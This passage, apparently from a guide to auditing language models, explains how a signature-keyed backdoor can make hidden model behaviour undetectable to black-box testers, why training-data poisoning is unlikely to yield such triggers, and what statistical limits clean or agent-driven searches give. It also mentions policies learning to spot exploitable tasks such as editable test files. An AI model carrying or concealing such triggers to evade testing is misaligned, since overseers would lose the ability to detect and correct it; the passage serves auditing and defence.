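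Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious developer can make such a search hopeless. Their method uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The developer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the classifier gives whatever output the developer wants. Otherwise it behaves as before. With the key, the developer can make any input trigger the backdoor by changing it slightly.

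A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do that, even if the tester can query both the original and the altered classifier as often as they like. Applied to a language model, the same construction would give a D(x) of zero on every input a tester could realistically find. The average, the maximum and every percentile in the test would then be zero, and an agent comparing the responses would find no difference.

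The theorem covers black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the models' outputs. Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that are undetectable even to a tester who has the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple kinds of network.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like this by accident. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. To acquire such a trigger, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggering inputs from others. A tester who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the training used could learn the same rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, training can't install the trigger. In experiments on four language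 models, Kaneko found no trigger that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

By similar reasoning, if a policy has learned to recognize exploitable tasks from its training data, someone with that data should be able to learn to recognize them too. But the theorem assumes that the tester already has examples of triggering inputs. It doesn't help anyone find the first one, and Kaneko notes that attackers can use sparse triggers to make such examples hard to get.

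### What a clean search justifies

A clean stratified sample puts an upper limit on the share of affected inputs in each group. In the example with 200 draws from each group, that limit would be 1.5%, with 95% confidence for each group separately. For a group that makes up 2% of inputs, this is 0.03% of all inputs. For the remaining 92%, it is 1.4% of all inputs, a much weaker limit than the 0.3% from a clean uniform sample of 1,000. Stratified sampling therefore gives more assurance about the suspected groups and less about everything else.

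An agent's search that finds nothing gives no such limit, because the agent chose its prompts instead of drawing them from a stated distribution. The result is more reassuring the more often the same search finds problems that exist. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a search that would find it 58% of the time and never raises false alarms. Finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If the search would find the behaviour only 22% of the time, as with the hardest *AuditBench* models, the chance falls to 8%.

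If the search finds a behaviour, testers still need a random sample to learn how common it is. They can also define a new group from what it found, such as all prompts that mention an editable test file, and draw fresh inputs from that group. The estimate shouldn't include the prompts the agent found, since it selected them for showing the behaviour.
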